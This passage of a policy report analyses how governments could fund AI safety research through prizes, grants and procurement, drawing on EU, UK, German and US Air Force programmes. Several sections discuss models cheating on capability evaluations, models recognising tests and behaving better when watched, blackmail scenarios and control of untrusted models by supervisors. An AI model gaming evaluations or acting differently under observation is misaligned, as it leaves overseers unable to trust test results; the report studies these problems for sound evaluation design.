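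Cheating by the model being tested causes further disputes. In June 2026, METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, published estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol that ranged from 11 hours to more than 270. The estimate depended on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated, and METR didn't consider the figures robust. Whether the model met a 100-hour milestone would have depended entirely on that scoring choice. A contract should therefore define cheating in advance and specify whether it counts as a failure or leads to a new attempt.

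The questions can also be wrong. In June 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI published a corrected version of its FrontierMath benchmark that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Such errors are especially damaging when a milestone allows no failures. If testers drew 299 questions from a pool in which 1% of the answer keys were wrong, a model that never made a mistake would pass just 5% of the time. A fair contract would let developers challenge a question after the test and have an independent party decide the challenge.

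### When a model recognises the test

Testing behaviour works only if a model behaves in the test as it would in use. A model may detect signs of a test, such as a contrived scenario, invented-looking names or a request that resembles a known benchmark. If it behaves better in those cases, the test overstates its safety. Training may produce this effect by rewarding caution in situations that look like tests, even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone.

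Suppose a model recognises 90% of the 299 test questions as tests and always behaves well when it does. Only about 30 questions then measure how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. If it passes all 30, the testers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate in such cases is below about 10%, not the 1% they thought they had established. They can't correct for this if they don't know how many questions the model recognised.

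A model's ability to detect that it is being tested distorts some measurements more than others. A model that can't answer a chemistry question still can't answer it after detecting the test. But Wang and colleagues used fictional scenarios to measure whether models would blackmail people or leak documents, and a model could have refrained from blackmail only because it detected the fiction. Good behaviour in such a test is therefore weak evidence of how a model would behave in real use, though bad behaviour is still a reason for concern.

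A prize could make the problem worse, because a developer would improve its chance of winning by training its model on thousands of test-like scenarios, even if the model learned only to recognise that kind of scenario. Testers could respond by building scenarios from real records of how people use AI agents, or by comparing the model's behaviour in tests with a sample of its behaviour in use. If interpretability methods became reliable enough, testers might also look inside the model for signs that it has recognised the test.

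### Which safety goals can a funder check?

The table ranks goals roughly from the easiest to check to the hardest.

| Goal | How a funder could check success | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|
| A formal proof about a program | Software verifies every step | Harms that the theorem doesn't mention |
| Secure hardware for verifying how people use AI chips | Hired attackers try to defeat the device | Attackers with more time and money |
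| Factual accuracy | Testers ask questions with known answers | Errors on subjects without an answer key |
| Control of an untrusted model | Testers count the malicious actions that a supervisor catches | Kinds of attack the testers didn't try |
| Interpretability | Testers hide a behaviour in a model and see who finds it | Behaviour that nobody planted |
| Alignment | Experts weigh all the evidence | Behaviour that appears only outside tests |

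A proof is the only entry that can be checked without sampling, but the funder still has to choose the right theorem. A program could provably never send data to an unapproved address and still leak it through an approved one. Proofs are also much easier to get for ordinary software than for a large neural network, because nobody knows how to write "does no harm" as a mathematical statement about a network's output.

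Delaney places control somewhere between hardware and alignment. He thinks some interpretability problems would suit prizes, such as finding a trigger that the organisers have hidden in a model, because the organisers already know the answer. But he warns that the field changes so quickly that a prize for a particular approach could be largely irrelevant within a year.

Factual accuracy is relatively easy to check, but it is a weak candidate for public money because customers already pay for it and it tends to improve as models get larger. Hardware security is a stronger candidate, and a failed attack is meaningful evidence of security if the attackers were competent and had something to gain.

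### Protecting the test

Secret questions are the simplest protection against memorised answers, but keeping them secret is harder than it seems. Singh and colleagues note that a developer that runs its own model for the Arena can collect every question people send to it. A government that tested a model over the internet would reveal its questions to the developer in the same way. To avoid this, it would have to run the model on its own computers or write new questions after every attempt. Secrecy also makes errors in the questions harder to find, so the government could publish each set after its milestone and use a new set for the next one.

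Limiting attempts also helps, but one attempt may be too few. With three attempts at the 299-question test, a model with a 0.5% error rate has a 53% chance of passing, compared with 0.7% for a model with a 2% error rate. Allowing three attempts would reduce the government's confidence from 95% to about 86%, but requiring 406 correct answers in a row instead of 299 would restore it. Singh and colleagues recommend similar rules for the Arena, including a public limit of perhaps three versions tested at once and permanent publication of every score. In an open contest, the government would also have to stop developers from getting extra attempts by entering through partners.

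Paying independent testers for each flaw they find gives them a reason to keep looking. Rehse and colleagues propose paying testers more for flaws that are more harmful or more novel, with separate validators deciding whether each one counts. The developer would pay the testers, so it would save money by finding its own flaws first. In a prize contest, making entrants pay would discourage small teams, so the government might pay instead.

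The ZEW team later tested part of this idea in two online experiments, reported in *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2025). They paid 521 people in the first and 554 in the second to provoke a small chatbot into harassment. Some earned a bonus based only on how harassing its replies were, while others' bonus also depended on how much the replies differed from earlier ones. Paying for novelty led people to try new subjects, but they got less harassment out of the chatbot, and the average combined score for novelty and harassment fell. The novelty bonus gave better value for money in the first experiment, where it could only reduce people's pay, but not in the second, where it could only increase their pay.

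The paper is an unfinished draft that covers only amateurs and one kind of harm, so it offers little evidence about how experts would attack a leading model. Still, it suggests that a government shouldn't assume a bonus for originality will uncover more serious flaws. The government could check its testers by planting some flaws, as DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge did with software. If the testers missed most of the planted flaws, their finding no others would be weak evidence that the model had none.

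A prize also needs safeguards against contestants bribing testers. A developer about to win €40 million could easily pay a tester more than a €10,000 bounty to keep quiet about a flaw. Bribery is much harder when there are many testers who don't know each other, because the developer would have to pay off everyone who found the flaw.

The EU could pay half of the reward when a model passed and the rest two years later if no serious fault had emerged among real customers. A million real uses would expose faults that no affordable test could find, and it would no longer matter whether the model had recognised the test. At a discount rate of 8%, a reward worth €40 million today would have to rise only to about €43 million to make up for the delay. But the developer might replace the model within months, and would have a reason to hide faults until the second payment. The EU would need to set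 a minimum period of use and have independent access to incident records.

Expert panels can judge work that no formula can measure, especially in alignment. Delaney warns that contestants who can guess the judges' tastes will try to impress them rather than do good work. He also suggests that funders who pay later could use more advanced AI to save the judges time, though they would then have to trust that AI.

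A panel might be more useful as a check on a written test. It could refuse to pay for a model that met the written rules through an obvious trick, such as the program that always answers "unsafe". If a firm saw a 10% chance that the panel would reject a genuine success, the €40 million prize would have to rise to about €44 million, far less than the €179 million that the strict 299-question test would require. The panel would have to publish its grounds for refusal before the contest began, since firms that feared an arbitrary veto would put the risk much higher than 10%.

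## Should the criteria be technology-neutral?

Criteria are technology-neutral when they state the result a developer must achieve and leave the method open. Rehse and Valet want their programme to be neutral in this sense and to produce technological breakthroughs. These aims can conflict, because a neutral payment rewards the cheapest way to reach the milestone, which may be a small improvement to an existing model.

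### Three ways to write the same milestone

A government can define a milestone by a system's outcomes in use, its performance on a test, or its design. Here is a factual-accuracy milestone in all three forms, with invented numbers.

| Form | What the developer must show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Over six months of use, auditors who check a random sample find at most 1 wrong factual statement in 100 | Payment comes late, and the result depends on what customers ask |
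| Test performance | The system makes at most 12 errors on 2,000 unpublished questions | The test may suit some kinds of system better than others |
| Design | The system looks up every factual statement in an approved database before it answers | A system can follow the method and still be wrong |

Design criteria are appealing because an official can check them by inspecting the software, and the EU has used them in its own AI contests. The Large AI Grand Challenge of 2023 required a language model with at least 30 billion parameters, trained from scratch, according to MDIA, Malta's digital innovation authority. For its successor, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, the European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) set the minimum at the equivalent of 400 billion parameters. Cineca (2026), an Italian supercomputing centre, also lists as a requirement a modular architecture such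 as "mixture of experts", in which only part of the model works on each piece of text.

The EU required a general-purpose model with at least 400 billion parameters, a scale the European Commission associates with the world's most advanced systems. But a parameter count measures a model's size, and smaller models sometimes perform better. The Decoder's *Tiny AI model outperforms o3‑mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro in ARC‑AGI benchmark* describes a model with 7 million parameters, about 57,000 times fewer than the EU's minimum, that beat much larger models at abstract puzzles. That model can't hold a conversation, so it would be useless for the EU's purpose, but the rule would also exclude a compact general-purpose model, which would be very useful.

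### The case for leaving the method open

Neutral criteria preserve the main advantage of pull funding, which is that officials don't have to choose a method or a team in advance. They also still make sense if developers move to a different architecture, since a standard such as "at most 1 wrong statement in 100" means the same thing for a language model as for whatever replaces it.

A British programme shows how quickly a funder's choice of method can become outdated. ARIA, the UK's agency for high-risk research, committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, which according to ARIA (2025) would combine scientific world-models with mathematical proofs to give quantitative safety guarantees. One part, worth £18 million according to ARIA's *Funded projects*, would have paid a non-profit to develop the machine learning that the method needed. ARIA cancelled that part in November 2025, shortly before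 applications closed. The programme's director, David Dalrymple, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that leading models had improved faster than he expected and that many of the capabilities would probably now arrive by default. ARIA kept the programme's mathematical tools and widened their use.

Because ARIA was giving a grant, it could stop before choosing a recipient. If it had promised £18 million to the first team to build the specified system, it would have had to pay for something it no longer wanted or break its promise. A technology-neutral prize for the capability itself would have only partly solved this problem. It would have stayed open to the leading AI companies, but it might have paid one of them for progress that company was about to make anyway.

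### A patch for €20 million or an architecture for €60 million

Suppose a developer could reach the factual-accuracy milestone either by patching an existing model, at a cost of €20 million, or by building a new architecture, at a cost of €60 million. Assume both would certainly work and neither would bring in extra sales.

If the government offers €20 million to anyone who passes, it gets the patch at cost, but nobody tries the new architecture, which costs €60 million. If it offers €60 million, a developer with a patch can collect €40 million more than it needed. The government may still not get the architecture, because under ZEW's rule only the first team to pass gets paid, and a team building a new architecture will probably finish after a team patching an existing system. The government could pay every team that passes, but it would then spend €120 million on two projects that cost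 €80 million.

*Technology Neutral vs. Technology Specific Procurement* (Fabra and Montero, 2022) studies the same problem in markets such as renewable energy. A government wants to buy power from many solar and wind suppliers but doesn't know their exact costs. In a neutral auction, all suppliers compete for one price, so the cheapest projects win, but the government overpays most of the solar farms because they get the same price it takes to attract the last wind farm. With separate auctions, the government can pay solar less, but it has to decide how much of each to buy before it learns what they cost.

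When the two kinds of power are equally useful, the neutral auction is better if

*S*² > *λ*²*D*² / (1 + 2*λ*)

where *D* is the cost difference that the government expects between the technologies, *S* is the typical size of its error about that difference, and *λ* is the extra cost to society of raising a euro in tax. If *λ* is 0.2, the neutral auction wins once the typical error exceeds about 17% of the expected difference. Officials who know little about costs should therefore lean towards neutrality, at least in an auction.

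A milestone payment, however, is a price that the government posts in advance. Fabra and Montero find that posting a separate price for each of two technologies is always better than posting one price for both, if raising taxes costs society anything. A single price is no more flexible, since suppliers of each technology adjust to their own price.

Separate auctions can save the government a lot of money. Fabra and Montero simulated a Spanish auction for 3,000 megawatts of renewable power, using data on projects from 2019. In a middle case, with *λ* at 0.2 and unrelated surprises in solar and wind costs, the government paid 53% more in a neutral auction than under the best possible design, but only 4% more in separate auctions. The total cost to society differed much less, at 9.1% above the best design for the neutral auction and 8.5% for the separate ones, because separate auctions chose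 some needlessly expensive projects. A neutral auction with a minimum share reserved for each technology, the format Spain used, came within 1.4% of the best design's total cost.

### How far the comparison carries over to AI

Officials can tell a solar panel from a wind turbine, but they may find it harder to tell a patch from a new architecture in AI, where developers often combine old and new components. If officials offered €20 million for patches and €60 million for new architectures, a developer with a patch could gain up to €40 million by presenting it as a new architecture, and that description might be partly accurate.

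Fabra and Montero also study known technologies with many competing suppliers, whereas an AI safety prize may have few contestants and no working method. They find that market power tends to favour the neutral approach and warn that lobbying can distort the split between technologies. EnergyEcoLab (2023), a research group at Fabra's university in Madrid, adds that the Spanish result may not hold where technologies differ less in cost or the regulator cares less about overpaying firms.

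If the €60 million architecture reaches the same milestone as the patch and has no other advantage, the government should pay €20 million for the patch. The architecture is worth more only if it does something the milestone doesn't measure, such as making later improvements possible. In Fabra and Montero's model, too, the case for treating two technologies separately is stronger the less they can substitute for each other.

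Rehse and Valet think a new architecture might be worth more than a patch, because they expect patches to stop working before AI is safe. If they are right, technology-neutral milestones could still pay for a breakthrough. The government could offer €20 million for a first milestone that a patch can reach and €60 million for a second that no patch can reach. It would spend €80 million in total without overpaying, and the rules wouldn't have to mention architecture. But officials would need to know where patches stop working. If a developer reached the second milestone with a patch that cost €30 million, it would collect €60 million and the new architecture would stay untried, though the public would at least have a model that met the higher standard.

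### How neutral wording can still favour a method or a firm

Most technology-neutral milestones would in practice rely on tests, and a test designed around today's models can exclude other methods without naming them. Doing well on Chatbot Arena, for example, requires a model that can chat pleasantly about almost anything. A medical system that answers only questions it can verify would do badly, and a separate program that checks other models' answers couldn't enter. Requiring entrants to be nearly as useful as the best general model would also exclude most teams that hadn't trained a very large model. Testing usefulness only on the subjects that the safety test covers would admit more of these teams.

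Even identical testing conditions can suit one design better than another. The standard software for the ARC-AGI-3 games lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes down. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that this hid what GPT-5.6 Sol could do, and reported much higher scores when the model kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long sessions. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* supports its claim that the set-up matters. It reported that Astra did far better with OpenAI's features at the lowest reasoning setting than with the standard software at the highest.

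ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score and labels each one. In a prize contest, letting entrants bring their own software would be fairer to unusual designs, but it would also help companies that can afford to build and tune that software.

Resource requirements can also narrow the field. A university with a promising safety technique needs a strong model to apply it to, but the weights (parameters) of many leading models are secret. A performance floor that only those models can meet would prevent anyone but their owners from winning. Testing also costs money. Astra's runs through ARC-AGI-3 cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each. Entry rules sometimes add another barrier. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge* says applicants had to demonstrate experience in developing large-scale models, which few newcomers have.

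### Separate tracks and harder tests

One remedy is to reserve some money for new ideas, whatever they score. The 2025 ARC Prize contest had one track for scores and another for papers. The score track attracted 1,455 teams, and its $25,000 first prize went to Nvidia researchers who reached 24%. According to Nvidia, they had fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter version of an existing model. The $50,000 first prize for papers went to the paper on the 7-million-parameter model, which scored about 8% on the same benchmark.

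The results also show how difficult it would be to separate patches from new architectures. ARC Prize (2025) describes the winning score entry as combining an improved version of an earlier approach with components based on the tiny model. If developers had been required to choose between a patch track and an architecture track, this entry would not have clearly belonged in either. ARC Prize avoided this problem by asking judges to reward a paper's contribution, but that meant relying on the judges' taste. Germany's SPRIND goes further and excludes incremental work from its contests.

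A government could instead pay more for results that hold up on unfamiliar kinds of test. New questions of a familiar kind may not be a sufficient check. ARC Prize suspects that models have overfitted even to its private puzzles, because these resemble the public ones. As evidence, it reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the puzzles' colours correctly, although its instructions represented them only as numbers and never mentioned ARC.

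Suppose the government pays €20 million to every developer that passes the announced test and a €50 million bonus to those that also pass a kind of test they have never seen. If a patch has a 10% chance of passing the unseen test, its developer expects €25 million. If the new architecture has an 80% chance, its developer expects €60 million, which exactly covers its cost. The government overpays the patch's developer by €5 million on average instead of €40 million, and nobody has to decide what counts as an architecture. If a patch passed the unseen test as often as the architecture, its developer would expect the same payment, but the patch would also have delivered the same result.

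The bonus looks more promising than tracks based on design, provided developers trust the hidden test. A government could choose a test it expected everyone to fail, but it could reassure developers by depositing the test with an independent body before the contest opened.

### Helping small entrants

Computing credits would let teams without their own data centres take part. The Large AI Grand Challenge gave four start-ups 8 million hours of supercomputer time and €1 million to share, according to LUMI, one of the two supercomputers they used. Credits are push funding, so someone has to choose who gets them before seeing results, which brings back some of the judgement that neutral criteria were meant to avoid. The EU could limit this by giving small credits to many teams and larger ones to those that pass an early test. The Frontier AI Grand Challenge instead offered a single winner up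 to 2.5% of the EU's shared supercomputing capacity for a year.

Credits wouldn't give anyone access to secret weights. To address this, the government could have all entrants work on the same openly available model, or pay a leading developer to let outsiders test their techniques on its systems.

A prize could also limit how much computing each entry may use, as ARC Prize does. The limit helps small teams compete but keeps entries behind the leading systems. In 2025, the winning entry scored 24% at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle, while the best system outside the contest scored 54% at about $30 per puzzle. A safety method that works only under the limit might be of little use to the companies with the largest models.

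### Revising criteria without breaking promises

Criteria that nobody revises will eventually reward the wrong thing. In late 2025 ARC Prize expected ARC-AGI-3 to require new ideas, and by September 2026 Astra had nearly solved it. If a safety project takes three years and its test becomes obsolete after one, the government will pay for an achievement that has become routine.

But a firm that fears a rule change will want a larger prize. In the monitor example, a 20% chance that new criteria would make the firm's work ineligible raises the prize it needs from €40 million to €50 million. Letting officials rewrite the criteria whenever they liked would also bring back the hold-up problem.

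Scheduled revision would reduce this risk. The government could review its tests every year but apply changes only to unopened milestones, and let registered developers use the old criteria for a fixed period, perhaps three years. ARC Prize similarly announced its new format months ahead and kept the old grand prize open for another year. If a milestone became pointless during the fixed period, the contract could set a cancellation fee that covered what registered developers had spent. If three firms had documented €15 million of costs in total, the government would pay them that amount instead of a €40 million prize.

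Some changes can't wait three years, such as replacing a test whose questions have leaked. The contract could let the government substitute new questions at any time, provided an independent body confirms that they are of the same kind and difficulty. It should not let the government raise the pass mark because a rival's model has improved, since that would take the reward away from firms that started work when the goal still looked difficult.

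## When is a prize better than a grant or a purchase contract?

A prize needs a goal that will still be worth paying for when somebody reaches it. Grants don't have this requirement, because the funder pays for the work and can turn to another question once the money runs out. However, the funder pays even if the work produces nothing.

The table compares five ways of funding research in their usual form. Real agreements vary, especially on who owns the results.

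| | Grant | Research contract | Pre-commercial procurement | Prize | Advance market commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the method? | The researcher, with the funder's approval | Mostly the funder | Each supplier, though the funder picks the suppliers | The contestant | The supplier |
| Who bears the technical risk? | The funder | Mostly the funder | Mostly the funder, one phase at a time | The contestant | The supplier |
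| When does money arrive? | During the work | During the work or on delivery | In each phase | After success | After sales |
| What must the funder verify? | That the plan is good and the work takes place | That the supplier did the agreed work | Which suppliers deserve another phase | That the result meets the goal | That the product meets the specification and buyers take it |
| Who owns the results? | Usually the researcher | Often the funder | Usually the supplier, with some rights for the funder | Usually the contestant | The supplier |
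| What happens on failure? | The researcher keeps the money | The funder pays for the work done | The supplier keeps its fees but may get no more | The contestant gets nothing | The supplier gets nothing |

An ordinary purchase contract suits a product that already exists or nearly does. ETIP Bioenergy's *Legal Aspects of PCP Calls* (2026), a set of slides from a European bioenergy network, bases the choice of procurement method on whether research is still needed. If it is, a public buyer can use pre-commercial procurement. If firms only need to scale up production or adapt an existing product, the buyer can announce the quality and price it wants, set a deadline, test what firms offer and buy in volume.

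### What officials know and what firms know

Wright (1983), in *The Economics of Invention Incentives*, compared patents, prizes and research contracts. According to *Prizes vs Patents*, an online guide to the economics of prizes, the lesson is that the best mechanism depends on what the sponsor knows. The comparison also applies to grants, which Clancy and Moschini (2013), in *Incentives for innovation*, count as a kind of contracted research.

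Suppose an agency has a list of possible projects that cost €20 million each. Half are good, with a 50% chance of producing something worth €100 million to the public. The other half aren't worth doing, either because their chance of success is only 10% or because success would be worth only €20 million. The agency can hire firms to do the research, offer €40 million for each working result, or leave firms to rely on patents. A patent owner can collect half of an invention's value from customers, but the high price shuts out some buyers, so a tenth of the value is lost.

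The table gives the average public benefit per project on the list, after subtracting the cost of the research.

| What only the firms know | Contract | Prize | Patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €15m | €15m | €12.5m |
| Their chance of success | €10m | €15m | €12.5m |
| The value of success | €10m | €10m | €12.5m |

A prize can screen out poor projects when only the firms know their chances of success. Without that information, an agency that hires firms has to fund every project or none, but a firm with a 10% chance of winning a €40 million prize won't spend €20 million on the attempt. If the agency knows as much as the firms, it can restrict both contracts and prizes to the good projects.

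A prize doesn't help when the agency can't tell what a result is worth, because it pays the same €40 million for a nearly useless invention as for a valuable one. A patent works better in this case, because a firm that knows its invention would be worth only €20 million expects to earn €5 million from customers and so doesn't start work on it.

The contract never beats the prize in this table, but only because the example ignores the cost of waiting for payment. Suppose a start-up has to spend its €20 million three years before it can win anything, and its investors want a return of 25% a year. The start-up's expected winnings would have to be about €39 million. A government that borrowed at 3% could fund the same research directly for about €22 million, including interest. Part of the difference compensates investors for a risk that taxpayers would otherwise carry, but for small teams the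 difference can still easily outweigh the benefit of sorting.

Patents are not much use for most AI safety work. Firms may know what their customers would pay, but sales don't reflect the value of protecting anyone else. That leaves grants, contracts and prizes. The example adds another condition for using a prize, that officials should know roughly what success is worth. Whether these conditions hold depends on the research problem, and Maurer and Scotchmer argue that funding mechanisms can only be compared within specific creative environments.

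### Three safety problems, three instruments

A grant seems clearly the best way to fund work on a theory of deceptive behaviour, which would explain why a model trained to be honest might still learn to mislead people. Nobody can say in advance what a good theory would look like, so officials couldn't specify what would earn payment. Researchers probably don't know their own chances of success much better than expert reviewers do, so a prize would lose most of its advantage in sorting strong candidates from weak ones. Many researchers also need a salary while they work. If theories became precise enough to predict which of several models would mislead people, a funder could then offer a prize for the best predictions on models that the contestants hadn't seen.

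A tamper-resistant chip for verifying how a data centre uses its AI hardware is much easier to specify and test, and several designs might work. But prototypes are expensive, and a data centre has little reason to buy a device that monitors it. Through pre-commercial procurement, the government could fund the early work by paying six teams for designs and the best three for prototypes. It could then create demand by promising to buy a set number of the finished chips. A prize would still be useful for rewarding outsiders who break a prototype, since attacks can cost far less than fabrication and a successful one is easy to recognise.

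Special funding is hardest to justify for making a model more factual, since customers already pay for accuracy. A government that wants accuracy for its own use can require it in its next purchase contract. It might need to pay for research where the private market is small, for example to get reliable answers in Maltese about disability benefits. But it would then be buying a specialised product for itself, and competitive procurement would usually be simpler than a public prize.

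### Britain's grants for alignment

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, runs a grant fund called the Alignment Project. According to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, an announcement by Britain's technology ministry (DSIT), the fund had about £27 million available when it awarded its first grants in February 2026. The grants went to 60 projects in eight countries, an average of about £450,000 each. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, roughly a fifth of the total, and other backers include Anthropic and Microsoft. Sharing the cost eases the spillover problem a little, because several companies help fund research that any of them might use.

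UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lets applicants choose both the question and the method, within AISI's research priorities. They first submit a problem statement of up to 500 words. Those who pass the first round spend four weeks improving their proposals with a research sponsor from the programme. A panel that doesn't include the sponsor then scores the proposals on criteria including novelty, feasibility and the team's record.

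The fund pays monthly in arrears, after recipients submit what the guidance calls "milestone-based reporting". This is push funding, because AISI selects recipients before they have any results and payment depends on the report. The guidance doesn't require a project to reach a fixed level of safety to be paid. A team that shows convincingly that a promising idea doesn't work can therefore recover its costs, whereas under a prize it would get nothing. In exceptional cases AISI may make one payment in advance, which matters for a small organisation that can't cover a month of salaries.

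With grants, AISI has to judge people and plans, so it may pass over an unknown researcher with an odd idea. Recipients also gain nothing extra from a great result except reputation and perhaps another grant. The first projects are too recent to show how often these problems occur.

Future funding is also uncertain. In February the ministry said a second round would open in the summer. UK AISI later said on the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. A grant fund can change its plans like this without breaking a contract, because it hasn't promised anything to people who have yet to apply.

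### A German competition in testing models

Cyberagentur, Germany's agency for cybersecurity innovation, chose pre-commercial procurement for its HEGEMON programme and announced the call in June 2025 (*HEGEMON researches evaluation and adaptation of generative foundation models for safety-critical applications*, 2025). Contractors adapt existing generative models for security agencies and build benchmarks to test them. The tasks are summarising texts about particular countries, turning satellite and aerial data into digital maps, and answering questions about a map.

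Cyberagentur pays for the research in full and lets participants keep the right to exploit their results. It selected four contractors, who compete over three years. Cyberagentur's *Europe’s path to a more transparent application of foundation models* describes tests after 9, 20 and 36 months. Each team submits its models and benchmarks to a separate platform, which tests them all under identical conditions and publishes a leaderboard.

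Having the teams test one another is a sensible way to find weak benchmarks, because each team wants to expose its rivals' mistakes. But it also gives each team a reason to write questions that suit its own model. Running every model on a neutral platform can't fully correct for that, because it doesn't remove the bias from the questions. The security agencies that will use the systems also contribute assessments, which should help.

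HEGEMON is about reliability in a few specialised tasks, so it won't show how to align a general-purpose model. It is relevant to safety prizes because the government is paying for the tests themselves. A prize for "reliable use in security work" would have been premature in 2025 because, according to Cyberagentur, no comprehensive benchmarks existed for that setting.

### SPRIND pays for the next stage

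At first sight, the €125 million Next Frontier AI Challenge, run by Germany's breakthrough innovation agency SPRIND, looks much closer to ZEW's proposed milestone scheme. It began in July 2026 with ten teams, according to SPRIND's *Ten Teams Selected for Next Frontier AI* (2026). The sums grow as the number of teams falls.

| Stage | Teams | Up to, per team | Total if every place is filled |
|---|---|---|---|
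| 1 | 10 | €3m | €30m |
| 2 | Up to 6 | €8m | €48m |
| 3 | Up to 3 | €15.5m | €46.5m |

In SPRIND's *Next Frontier AI Challenge* (2026), each payment funds work that the team has yet to do. According to the challenge's slides, teams receive "pre-committed funding" within days of selection. At the end of a stage, a jury reviews the evidence and decides whether a team should continue, change direction or stop. A team that did very well in the first stage and then left would get no reward for it, whereas under a milestone scheme it would collect the payment and could keep whatever exceeded its costs.

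The Challenge is therefore push funding with repeated selection. SPRIND's *Challenges for Tackling the Huge Trials of Our Time* describes these contests as pre-commercial procurement. The three winners receive no cash prize. Jano Costard, who runs the contests, told Science|Business that the trouble with offering one large prize is that teams need some money to begin with.

The design has advantages over a prize. A start-up doesn't have to finance two years of research, and SPRIND risks at most €30 million before it sees any work from the contest. The second-stage goals include having "validated or falsified" the team's ideas about how its system scales, so a well-supported negative result can count as progress. But teams work for the jury's approval, and a jury that prefers confident founders will favor them in all three selection rounds.

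The Challenge's stated goal is to create three European laboratories able to compete with the world's leading AI developers, not to improve safety. SPRIND plans to help each winner raise up to €1 billion, though an early version of its programme details warned that it couldn't guarantee this. To enter, a team needed an approach that promised at least a tenfold improvement in an area such as data efficiency or energy use. Neither the jury's four criteria nor the stage goals in the slides mention safety. If the contest succeeds, there will be three more developers whose safety research may need outside funding.

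One of SPRIND's rules would be worth copying in a safety programme. Teams own their results, but if they fail to commercialise them, SPRIND can require them to license the results to others on fair terms for up to three years after the agreement ends. Such a rule would be useful against a developer that won public money for a safety technique and then shelved it. It wouldn't help in the more likely case, where the developer used the technique in its own products and refused to share it.

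### What the US Air Force learned from loosening its calls

Good field evidence on the design of research funding is scarce. Some of the best comes from a programme that gives small firms research awards in two phases, one to test an idea and one to build a prototype. Through this programme, the US Air Force had traditionally asked for something very specific, such as a replacement for silver paint on aircraft. From 2018 it also ran "open" competitions, in which firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need.

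Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *Opening up Military Innovation*, using a regression discontinuity design. Three evaluators scored each application independently, and awards went to the highest-ranked applications until the budget ran out. Firms just above the cutoff should resemble firms just below it, so a jump in later outcomes at the cutoff is probably due to the award. The main analysis covered 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the programme.

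Winning an open award had substantial effects:

- The chance of later getting a military contract outside the programme rose by 11.4 percentage points, or 69% of the sample average.
- The chance of attracting venture capital rose by about 12 points.
- The chance of obtaining a patent rose by 8.9 points, and of obtaining an unusually original one by 7 points.

Conventional awards had no positive effect on any of these outcomes. They seemed to raise a firm's chance of winning more awards from the same programme, but the Air Force regards that as a failure because it wants firms to move on to real contracts. The open awards were also smaller, at about $50,000 compared with $150,000 for conventional ones.

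The estimates are imprecise, and Howell and colleagues urge caution about the exact size of the effect on military contracts, but their evidence on its direction is more convincing. Open competitions may have seemed more effective because they attracted better or younger firms, so the researchers looked separately at 507 firms that had applied to a conventional competition before trying an open one. With full controls, an open award still raised these firms' chance of a military contract by 15.1 percentage points, but the effect on venture capital was no longer statistically significant. They also found that conventional awards led to more and better patents when the call was less specific, as judged by how much the proposals differed from one another.

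Both kinds of award pay for research in advance, so the study does not directly compare prizes with grants. A technology-neutral prize lets firms choose how to solve a set problem, while an open call also lets them choose the problem. The Air Force could leave that choice to firms because it didn't have to define success beforehand. This supports keeping the Alignment Project's calls broad. It also shows a drawback of prizes: a funder that specifies the goal in advance misses good ideas for problems it hadn't noticed.

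The Air Force is also an unusual funder because a firm that impresses it can hope for contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars. This may explain why $50,000 made such a large difference. An AI safety agency with nothing further to buy might see a weaker effect. But open awards also benefited firms outside the aerospace and defence sector. Among those firms, the effect on military contracts was 16.4 points, compared with 9.4 points in the corresponding full sample.

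Howell and colleagues also found no effect from winning the second-phase award, which was worth $300,000 to $2 million, though the prospect of winning it may still have motivated firms in the first phase. The later payments in a staged contest like SPRIND's are the largest, but this result suggests that they don't necessarily do the most good.

### Combining the instruments

Funders can use more than one instrument. Maurer and Scotchmer observe that public and private sponsors together support a good deal of research, and explain why this sometimes makes sense.

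Paying firms a small grant to enter a contest, and the rest if they succeed, would reduce the cash problem. In the example above, the agency offered €40 million for a project that cost €20 million and had a 50% chance of working. It could instead pay €5 million at the start and €30 million on success. The agency would still pay €20 million on average, but a firm that failed would lose €15 million instead of €20 million. The payments would also still sort firms, because one with a 10% chance of success would expect only €8 million in total and so wouldn't do the research. Sorting works with any grant that covers less than the full cost, as long as the success payment is adjusted to keep the average at €20 million.

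This assumes that firms spend the grant on research. If they could keep the money without doing any, ten firms with no intention of competing would cost the agency €50 million. The agency could ask for receipts or restrict grants to teams that pass a cheap qualifying test, and DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge gave some small firms money to take part. Either way, the agency is back to choosing recipients. The entry grant also doesn't help when nobody can specify the goal, and the firm still has to find the other €15 million.

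Matching private investment is another way to avoid choosing badly. The Air Force later offered extra money in the second phase to firms that had raised funds elsewhere, and Howell and colleagues found that this made venture capital investment more likely. For AI safety, the flaw in matching is that it sends public money to projects that investors already like, such as tools that make chatbots more reliable, and would give nothing to a theory of deceptive behaviour.

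A third option is to reward the winner with a contract instead of cash, much as NASA's cargo programme led from milestone payments to purchases of flights. Howell and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Che and co-authors (2021) that follow-on contracts are the best reward when information is imperfect. For the tamper-resistant chip, a cash prize would pay the same whether or not data centres could install the winning design, while a supply contract would be worth little to a firm that couldn't manufacture it. But governments could become dependent on one supplier, which could raise its price once they had built their inspections around its chip. The contract would therefore need to fix the price early or require the winner to license a second manufacturer.

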